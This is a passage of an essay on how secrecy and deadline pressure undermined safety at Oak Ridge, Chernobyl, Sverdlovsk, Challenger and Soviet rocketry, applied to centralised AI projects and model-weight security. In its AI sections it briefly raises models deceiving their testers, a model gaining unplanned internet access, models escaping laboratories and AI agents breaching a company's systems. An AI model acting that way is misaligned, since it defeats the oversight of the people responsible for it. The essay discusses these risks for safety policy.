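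The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered how this secrecy affected safety while investigating a different problem. Feynman recalled that Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and Segrè wanted to go there and watch. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep what Los Alamos knew at Los Alamos. When Segrè was finally allowed in, he saw workers wheeling along a tank of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium in the same way, and they said they would, because they saw no reason not to.

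The Army had considered the danger and got it wrong. Officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons split uranium much more easily. In water, less than a tenth as much uranium can start a chain reaction.

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the plant and note every place where uranium would collect. Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept in one place, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found that the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes of uranium in one room but had missed another stack on the other side of the wall.

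The remedy was simply to space the boxes out and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the workers these instructions without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that it was impossible for people "to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works". On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves, and designed a new plant meant to ensure that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. When Feynman came back to inspect the blueprints, he pointed at a symbol he did not understand and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that their design did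 not protect against it.

This is Feynman's own account, and he told it for laughs, though the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. He said the plant would have blown up, but an explosion like Hiroshima's was very unlikely, because uranium that starts to react in a tank heats up and scatters before much of it can split. The danger was a burst of radiation that could kill anyone standing nearby. Such a burst occurred at Oak Ridge in June 1958, when uranium solution ran into a drum and started a chain reaction, exposing eight workers to radiation.

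Keeping people ignorant also slowed them down. Feynman took over a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, they solved nine in the next three months. Some of the improvement must have come from running several problems at once and from having a new boss, since the previous one had neglected the group to play with the machines. But the soldiers invented several of the better methods, which they could hardly have done without understanding the work.

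### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

A little over ten years before the Chernobyl disaster, a reactor of the same design had a serious accident near Leningrad. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024) reconstruct it in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, mainly from the memoirs of people who worked at the plant.

In the early hours of 30 November 1975, the crew was taking one of the reactor's two turbines out of service for repair. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the safety system shut the reactor down. Xenon gas began to build up in the core, an effect called reactor poisoning that American officials had cut from the Smyth Report. The crew could either let the reactor stop completely, which would have meant a lot of lost electricity generation, or try to get it back to power quickly. Meeting the output target took priority at the plant, so the crew chose to restart.

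To overcome the xenon, the operators broke the operating rules by pulling out almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Most of the core remained poisoned, but a small region around one fuel channel regained power and overheated. The channel burst, and operators later had to remove almost a hundred damaged fuel assemblies. Nobody warned the local population about the radioactivity that escaped, estimates of which range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

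The Leningrad plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately dull name for the ministry that made nuclear weapons. Chernobyl, which was due to get the same type of reactor, belonged to the Ministry of Energy. The weapons ministry investigated the accident itself and did not let energy ministry staff take part or read the findings. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl who was at Leningrad, went to the control room the day after the accident and asked to see the log, but the director had forbidden staff to share it with people from the other ministry. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel.

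Much of this comes from former employees who are still arguing about who was to blame. But *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency by an advisory group of international nuclear experts, confirmed the most important point, that the operating staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident.

They did learn part of the lesson, in the form of a rule. After 1975 the designers required crews to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, according to one of the accounts that Yusov and colleagues used. The operators at Chernobyl knew about the limit, but the IAEA group found that they thought it was there to help them keep the power evenly spread through the core. As in the situation Feynman had warned the colonel about, they did not know that going below the limit could make the reactor unstable and its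 emergency shutdown dangerous.

The shutdown system was dangerous because of how its rods were designed. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, there was 1.25 metres of water below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core for a few seconds, until the absorbing part of the rod arrived.

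Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered this flaw in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said he would change the design, but did not. He also proposed a limit on how many rods a crew could withdraw completely, which was never added to the operating instructions. Because he did notify the other plants, secrecy is not the whole explanation. Many people in the industry believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur, and the problem seems to have been forgotten.

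Those conditions did occur on 26 April 1986. The crew at Chernobyl was preparing a test when the reactor's power fell almost to zero, and xenon built up. They withdrew most of the rods to raise the power, and went ahead with the test at less than a third of the planned power. At the end of the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The power surged and destroyed the reactor. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but the IAEA group thinks inserting the rods was probably decisive.

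A Soviet commission concluded in 1991 that the crew might have behaved differently if they had known about Leningrad and Ignalina. A warning would not have guaranteed caution, since the crew at Leningrad had knowingly broken the rules. But operators will break a rule much more readily if they think it only keeps the power even than if they know it prevents an explosion.

The concealment continued after the disaster. In August 1986 Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking the rules, and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisory group found the explanation plausible and repeated it in its first report. Soviet experts acknowledged the flaw in 1987, and in 1992 the group corrected its account, noting that some of the supposed violations had not broken any rules. Its members were competent, but they had relied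 on information from the government they were examining.

Publishing the facts does not guarantee that anyone will learn from them. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was known worldwide, but the Soviet nuclear industry did not act on its lessons.

### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. A Soviet medical journal reported the following year that livestock had probably eaten contaminated fodder and that people had caught the disease by handling or eating the meat, as Meselson recounts in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials maintained their account for about ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party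 at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible.

The Sverdlovsk outbreak killed at least 66 people. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, established its cause by working out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther south along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Cases caused by bad meat would not have followed the wind, so the spores must have escaped into the air from the laboratory.

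The cause of the leak may have been trivial. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He was probably repeating what he had heard, because he belonged to the civilian part of the programme and the leak happened in the military part. He also speculated that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city centre.

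Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless the patient quickly gets the right antibiotics. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and those authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. Doctors in the city identified the disease, and health workers began vaccinating people in mid-April. But a doctor looking for bad meat asks patients what they have eaten, while one who knew about the leak could have used the wind direction to find the people at risk and treated them before they fell ill.

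The Soviet government had a particular reason to lie about the laboratory, which was part of a weapons programme that broke a treaty it had signed. But it also concealed fatal accidents in its space programme, where it had no treaty violation to hide. Oak Ridge suggests that the problem was not only Soviet. The American Army had no wish to deceive anyone there, yet its ordinary security rules left workers handling uranium in a way that could have killed them. The Soviet system had nobody in Segrè's position, who could insist on seeing for himself and then appeal to someone above the Army.

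### Guarding the weights

The strongest case for secrecy in AI concerns model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined five levels of security by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
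| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Companies may be unable to reach the top security level alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the RAND work for the conclusion that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government assistance. A government can contribute intelligence about attackers and experience of guarding nuclear weapons. A secret project also would not have to keep copies of its model on machines that customers can reach, as a company selling to millions of people does.

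A breach at Anthropic in 2026 showed how exposed AI companies were. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through another firm's software, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The agents got in within 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside security research, which Cathedral denied.

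In the other case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Neither incident involved the theft of a model, and business systems are usually easier to enter than the machines that hold the weights. Still, a foreign intelligence service could attempt something far more sophisticated than an attack that took a start-up less than a day. The OpenAI case, if the accusation is true, would be an insider attack, which is harder for a government to prevent. Fuchs and Hall both spied from inside a fenced military laboratory with censored mail. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, America's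 electronic spying service. The following year, attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

A government would probably protect the model weights better than the companies do now. It is less clear whether it would have to merge the companies first. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by the research group Forethought, argues that a single project would be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and access to the best government protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, because it would hold the most valuable model in the world. Announcing it might provoke China to attack harder and sooner, before the defences were ready. A very large project could also be easier to get into than several small ones, because it would have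 more staff and more buildings.

Forethought does not know how these effects balance, but suggests that the balance would differ between thieves. Better defences would stop most criminals and weaker states, whose abilities would not grow just because the models were more valuable to steal. China has far more resources and would have a stronger motive than before. A merger is therefore more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing them. This reasoning seems right, and it weakens the case for a merger a good deal, because the main reason supporters give is keeping a lead over China.

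A government could also provide strong security for several companies, or require them to meet a high security standard before they train their largest models. Either approach would bring much of the benefit without creating a single target, although officials would have to inspect each company separately.

### What would classification hide?

A developer can protect its model weights without hiding its models' faults. It can keep the weights on a few isolated machines, give very few people access and still publish every dangerous thing the models do. Feynman made a similar distinction at Oak Ridge, where the engineers needed to know how neutrons behave in water but not how to build a bomb.

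A government that took over AI research would probably classify much more than the model weights. Outside testers would then need permission to publish, as well as security clearances, which can take many months and which most foreign researchers could not get. OpenAI disclosed the unplanned internet access that led to its second pause. Officials could easily classify the same event in a government laboratory, because rivals could learn from it how capable the model was and because it would embarrass the people in charge.

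Some findings should stay secret. A test that shows how to make a model design a dangerous virus is close to a recipe. But many other findings concern faults that several developers probably share, since they train their models in similar ways. If one laboratory found that a common training method taught models to deceive their testers, the others would need to know. That includes laboratories in China, because a model that escaped from one of them could do as much harm as one that escaped from an American laboratory.

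Safety inspectors can be a security risk themselves. They have to go everywhere and understand how the parts fit together, so they learn more than almost anyone else. Ord notes that George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge from 1944, was a Soviet spy. The sensible response is to vet inspectors very carefully. A security officer who knew about Koval might well want fewer of them, but removing them would restore the conditions that Segrè found.

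Hastings-Woodhouse suggests ways to ensure that warnings are passed on inside a government project. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which the American government set up in 1959 to rush intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. An employee with a safety concern could have a representative argue the case anonymously, and would have stronger legal protection as a whistleblower.

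These channels would have helped at Oak Ridge, where the people at the top could have fixed the problem as soon as they heard of it. They would have done less for Chernobyl, because the weapons ministry's leaders knew about the Leningrad accident and the people who needed the information worked for a different ministry. In Sverdlovsk, the city's doctors needed to be told. A warning system for AI would therefore have to reach other developers and the public as well as the project's own leaders.

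Secrecy can also cut leaders off from good advice. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science for Roosevelt, told the atomic scientists only to help make the bomb and not to consider or discuss policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists had done much of the best thinking on the subject and the politicians had spent very little time on it.

The American government doesn't own an AI laboratory, but it has already chosen secrecy for its AI testing. In November 2026 the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing frontier models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government has reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them. But a thief would gain nothing from knowing which models the framework covers or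 what happens when one fails. Outsiders also can't tell whether an official who finds a dangerous fault in one company's model has to warn the other companies.

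## What does the Challenger disaster show about pressure inside a government agency?

NASA, the American civilian space agency, was much more open than the Soviet nuclear ministries. Its engineers put their worries about the Space Shuttle's boosters in writing, and many of the managers responsible read them. NASA launched the Shuttle Challenger anyway on 28 January 1986, in colder weather than any previous launch. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

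President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the physical cause to a joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas. NASA engineers had called the joint's design unacceptable in 1977.

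### The joint

Each booster was a stack of four steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between the cases, and a layer of putty kept the heat away from them. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. The second ring was there in case the first failed.

Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected pressure inside the booster to squeeze the joint shut. In a 1977 test, the joint bent the other way and opened by up to 0.052 inches, so the second ring could lose contact with the metal just when it was needed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, urged a redesign. In 1979 he drafted a memo that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", but the Rogers Commission found no reply to it.

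In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew. The Shuttle's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials waived the requirement for the joint in March 1983. Many managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases, and five weeks after the accident Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as having a backup.

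### How the damage became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one, and nobody reported this to the senior review before the third flight. When more damage appeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had held in a laboratory test. Marshall therefore told NASA headquarters that the damage was acceptable, although the margin was less than 6%.

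Richard Feynman, who had inspected Oak Ridge during the war, sat on the commission and wrote his own appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it he rejected the idea that this was a margin. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he argued, the design has failed, because the beam should not have cracked, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three.

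One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to look for leaks, and from early 1984 they used a higher pressure so that the putty could not hide a leak. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them. The boosters showed damage in the field joints, which were assembled at the launch site, on one of the first nine flights and six of the next fifteen. NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure to be sure that each ring could seal.

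In April 1985 gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in a different joint, the one at the nozzle. That was almost twice the supposed maximum depth, and the ring had never sealed. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had solved the problem or justified going ahead. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. The top Shuttle officials did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

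In December 1985 Marshall wanted to clear old problems from its records, and Thiokol asked Marshall to close this one while Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a repair. Rogers asked Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, why he would do that. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell replied. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was an error.

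### The night before the launch

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, thought that cold made the problem worse. After a launch in January 1985 with the rings at 53°F (12°C), he had found black soot between them. Tests later that year supported him. Engineers compressed a ring, then moved the metal away to see whether the rubber stayed in contact with it. At 100°F it did. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a real booster, it would have had well under a second to do so. In July Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that the company could lose a flight.

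On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah told Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, that they were worried about the cold. He told Marshall, whose managers set up a telephone conference linking the three sites. In the main part, which began at 8:45 p.m., Lund presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight.

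The NASA officials on the line disliked this advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Mulloy pointed out that the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joint, and said a new one might prevent a launch until April. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked. Another participant objected that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

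Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed his managers photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for them again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without asking the engineers again, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching.

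Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready, but that night he felt he had to prove that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Mulloy regarded the matter as settled at his level. He spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager, later that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument. The joint was at about 31°F when the boosters lit, and the launch director testified that he would have waited for 53°F if anyone had told him about the argument.

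### What the earlier flights showed

The people on the call compared temperatures only among flights that had come back with damaged rings. Seven flights had damage in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which shows no clear pattern. The coldest and warmest of these each had two damaged rings. The link between temperature and damage appears only when the undamaged flights are included.

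| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

These figures come from the Rogers Commission's table of flights and exclude one flight whose boosters sank. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest. The higher leak-check pressure does not explain the pattern either. Among the fifteen flights that used it, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warm ones.

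In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis that used only data available before the launch. Each Shuttle had six field joints, and they assumed that the first ring in each had the same probability of damage, p, at a given temperature t in degrees Fahrenheit. The curve that best fits the 23 flights is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of damage. Because the temperature term is negative, each degree of cooling raises those odds by about 12%. The formula gives each ring about a 5% chance of damage at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, so about five of the six rings would be expected to suffer damage at 31°F.

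A damaged ring does not necessarily destroy a Shuttle, because gas must still get past the first ring and then the second. Allowing for this, the statisticians estimated the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F to be at least 13%. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

The 13% estimate is not very reliable, because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous Shuttle launch, at 53°F. But NASA could see that waiting was sensible without an exact figure. Thiokol had first suggested that day that NASA delay the launch until noon or the afternoon. The University of Waterloo has since used the case to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

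Feynman found a similar gap in estimates for the Shuttle as a whole. Working engineers put the chance of losing one at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or one in 67.5. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate.

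### The flight schedule

One explanation for the managers' behaviour is that NASA had promised too many flights. American Heritage's *Lost in Space* describes how the promise arose. In 1970 the House of Representatives tied 53 to 53 on an amendment to cut off money for the Shuttle and a space station, so the amendment failed. NASA had presented the Shuttle mainly as a way to supply the station. It now claimed that the Shuttle would save money by launching satellites, and changed the design to win the Air Force's support.

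A reusable spacecraft saves money only if it flies often. One early plan had the Shuttle flying every week, and in 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled fifteen for 1986, although it was already short of spare parts. Technicians had to take 45 parts from other Shuttles to get Challenger ready, and some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more. NASA also made late changes to make room for a senator and a congressman. A manager told the Rogers Commission that the political advantages of late changes had outweighed his team's objections.

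The hurry also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. That Shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, too late for the reviewers to consider them.

The commission found no evidence that the White House or anyone else outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day. The pressure came from promises NASA had made years earlier. After its own inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had contributed to unsafe launches. It accepted that Congress had helped create the pressure.

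### Normalisation of deviance

Schedule pressure explains only part of the history. NASA accepted the first burned ring in 1981, when the Shuttle had flown only twice and was still officially a test vehicle. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers studied it, found a reason why the damage was tolerable and took that reason through the approved reviews. They then treated such damage as normal and judged the next case against it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster.

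Vaughan argues that people followed the rules and that doing so led to the wrong decision. NASA expected engineers to support a warning with numbers, and Boisjoly had only photographs and a few test results. Its procedures let a project manager settle problems at his own level, as Mulloy did. Vaughan also blamed schedule pressure. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* lists "production pressures, allegiance to hierarchy, and rule-following" among the features of NASA's culture that she blamed.

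The Rogers Commission found that Marshall did break a NASA rule, which required it to tell the level above about a launch constraint. But obeying that rule might not have prevented the disaster. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the history alone should have led headquarters to require a repair before the next flight, but the launches continued. This is evidence against blaming the disaster mainly on poor communication.

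Normalisation better explains why experienced engineers accepted burned rings between 1981 and 1984, while the schedule better explains why both organisations would not stop flying in 1985 while they looked for a new design. Both explanations appear in what Mulloy said on the telephone, that the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit and that a new one could delay launches by months.

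### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Foam was never supposed to hit the Shuttle, but it had done so on most flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They also had a deadline, because NASA had promised to launch an important section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

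The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation had caused the accident as much as the foam had, and that the failings behind Challenger had returned. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so it does not independently confirm her theory. The record of earlier foam strikes is still strong evidence for her theory, because it shows the same pattern in a different part of the Shuttle.

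After the Challenger disaster, NASA redesigned the booster joint and set up a new safety office at headquarters. In *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, written after the disaster, Boisjoly warned that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had sufficiently reconsidered how it judged risk.

### Was the problem that NASA belonged to the state?

Challenger is weaker evidence against government control than it first appears, because a private company, Thiokol, made one of the worst decisions when it withdrew its advice against launching. NASA's George Hardy had said he would not overrule Thiokol, so the company could have stopped the launch by repeating that advice. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds "to accommodate a major customer". They had reason to worry, since the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work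 to a competitor. Commercial deadlines can also be dangerous outside government programmes, as with Boeing's 737 MAX.

NASA judged its own safety, a weakness more typical of a state body than of a company. A government regulator must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, but outside NASA only the president and Congress could have grounded the Shuttle. Inside the agency, the safety offices at Marshall and Kennedy reported to the managers whose work they checked. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across NASA and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety officer to the teleconference held the night before the launch. Congress had set up an outside safety panel after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, but it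 could only give advice, and there is no sign that it ever looked at the booster joint that failed.

NASA also could not go out of business. After the accident, Congress paid for a replacement Shuttle, and Thiokol kept its contract and redesigned the joint. An airline with the Shuttle's record would have lost its customers and then its insurance. It is hard to say how much this protection affected NASA's decisions before the accident, because its managers badly wanted to avoid one. But it meant the agency could survive a second disaster of the same kind.

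Government ownership does not make these weaknesses inevitable. *Reflections on safety* (2024), an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI risk standards, points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for certifying that its submarines' hulls are sound. Like NASA, the Navy is part of the state and faces deadlines, but it has not lost a certified submarine since it created SUBSAFE in response to the loss of the submarine Thresher in 1963. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified, partly because of schedule pressure, though the cause of its loss is still disputed.

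### What an AI project would share with the Shuttle

The leaders of a centralised AI project would probably face the same pressure to keep their promises as the Shuttle's managers did. To get the trillions of dollars that Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, they would have to tell Congress what the money would buy and when. He thinks developers could slow down once they had no domestic competitors. NASA had no domestic competitor in human spaceflight, yet its managers still found it hard to accept a short delay. The most important lesson of Challenger for his argument is that merging companies removes the pressure of domestic competition, but promises made to win funding can replace it.

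The Shuttle was also the country's main way of reaching orbit. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Rogers Commission said this reliance created a "relentless pressure" to fly more often, and that the country should not depend on a single launch system again. A centralised AI project would recreate that dependence, because halting it would halt all of the country's frontier AI research. If several companies did the research, one could stop to fix a fault while the others carried on, although they might well have the same fault.

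Aschenbrenner prefers that AI companies work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, an arrangement that closely resembles Thiokol's relationship with NASA. A laboratory with only one customer would struggle to keep giving that customer bad news. His example of a hard decision, whether to delay a training run over ambiguous test results, also resembles the teleconference. The outcome at NASA depended heavily on who had to prove their case. If engineers have to prove that a model is dangerous, ambiguous results will nearly always allow training to continue.

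*Reflections on safety* applies Challenger to AI developers in general, most of which are private. It warns that safety becomes secondary if developers build larger models first and evaluate the risks afterwards, and it compares their incomplete understanding of their models with NASA's incomplete understanding of the O-rings. The comparison is fair, but it may understate the difficulty for AI. Thiokol could cool a piece of rubber and measure the effect, and the important variable was temperature, which anyone could read from a thermometer, but AI developers often do not know which variable to measure. Like Challenger's launch at 31°F, the release of a more capable model is also outside the range of past experience, in this case by design, so a long run of harmless releases is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

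The companies did better than NASA in one way in 2026. OpenAI twice paused training after a safety incident, whereas NASA never grounded the Shuttle over a burned O-ring. But neither pause lasted more than two weeks, and it is too early to know whether AI developers will stay as cautious. People can take years to start treating a warning sign as normal, and more than four years passed between the first burned O-ring and the loss of Challenger.

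## What do the Soviet space failures show about political deadlines?

NASA's managers faced schedule pressure mostly because of promises they had made to win money from Congress. Soviet leaders could demand a launch directly, and no newspaper or opposition politician could ask afterwards why people had died.

Outsiders learned most of the details only after Soviet censorship collapsed in the late 1980s. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2000) reconstructed the story in *Challenge to Apollo*, largely from diaries, memoirs and newly opened files. One of his main sources was Boris Chertok, a senior engineer in the country's leading space design bureau. Chertok (2011) warned in *Rockets and People* that memoirs are inevitably subjective. Several of the engineers who spoke after 1988 also had reputations to defend.

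### The Nedelin catastrophe

In October 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the United Nations that his country was producing strategic missiles "like sausages from a machine". It had hardly any that could reach the United States. Mikhail Yangel's new missile, the R-16, was supposed to fill the gap. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin commanded the missile forces that were waiting for it and also chaired the State Commission that decided when to launch it, so the customer made the final decision on safety.

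The first launch was due on 23 October, but propellant leaked that evening. The commission postponed the launch by a day and ordered repairs while the missile was still full of toxic propellants that ignite on contact with each other. Draining it first would have taken longer.

Many accounts attribute the hurry to the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, which was two weeks away. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* describes Nedelin as apparently under pressure from Moscow. Yet Chertok recalled that work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*. If so, the engineers were rushing because their superiors wanted the missile even sooner, not because the work was late.

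On 24 October, after another delay, Nedelin went to the pad to find out what was going on. About 200 people were working near the missile. When someone suggested that he leave, he asked what there was to be afraid of. Half an hour before the planned launch, a fault in the control system started the second-stage engine, which set fire to the first stage beneath it. The system had no circuit to block a false command. Nedelin died in the fire. Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke.

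Siddiqi put the number of dead at 126 in 2000 and at nearly 90 in *Fighting Each Other* (2014). Other counts ranged from 92 to 165. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash and maintained this until 1989. Survivors could not discuss the disaster openly until 1990. According to Astronautix, the exiled scientist Zhores Medvedev reported in the West that a Moon rocket had exploded.

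### Gagarin and Bondarenko

Two weeks before the explosion, the Soviet leadership had approved a plan to put a man in space that December. The disaster disrupted several of the organisations involved, and the date slipped. Two test flights carrying dogs then failed in December. One capsule was going to land outside Soviet territory, where foreigners could have recovered it, so a bomb on board destroyed it. On the other flight, the rocket's third stage shut down early.

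Sergei Korolev, the spacecraft's chief designer, later suggested launching the first cosmonaut in late April 1961, in time for May Day. Khrushchev refused to tie the flight to a holiday, probably because he feared a public failure, and told Korolev to launch earlier or later. Korolev's bureau carried out two successful rehearsal flights in March, each with a dog and a life-size dummy, before Yuri Gagarin flew on 12 April.

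Officials even put Gagarin's safety above secrecy. The KGB's representative wanted a bomb on his ship too, but everyone else on the commission refused. They also decided to announce the flight as soon as he reached orbit, so other countries could help find him if he landed in the wrong place. A secretive state with a political interest in being first could still choose to be fairly careful.

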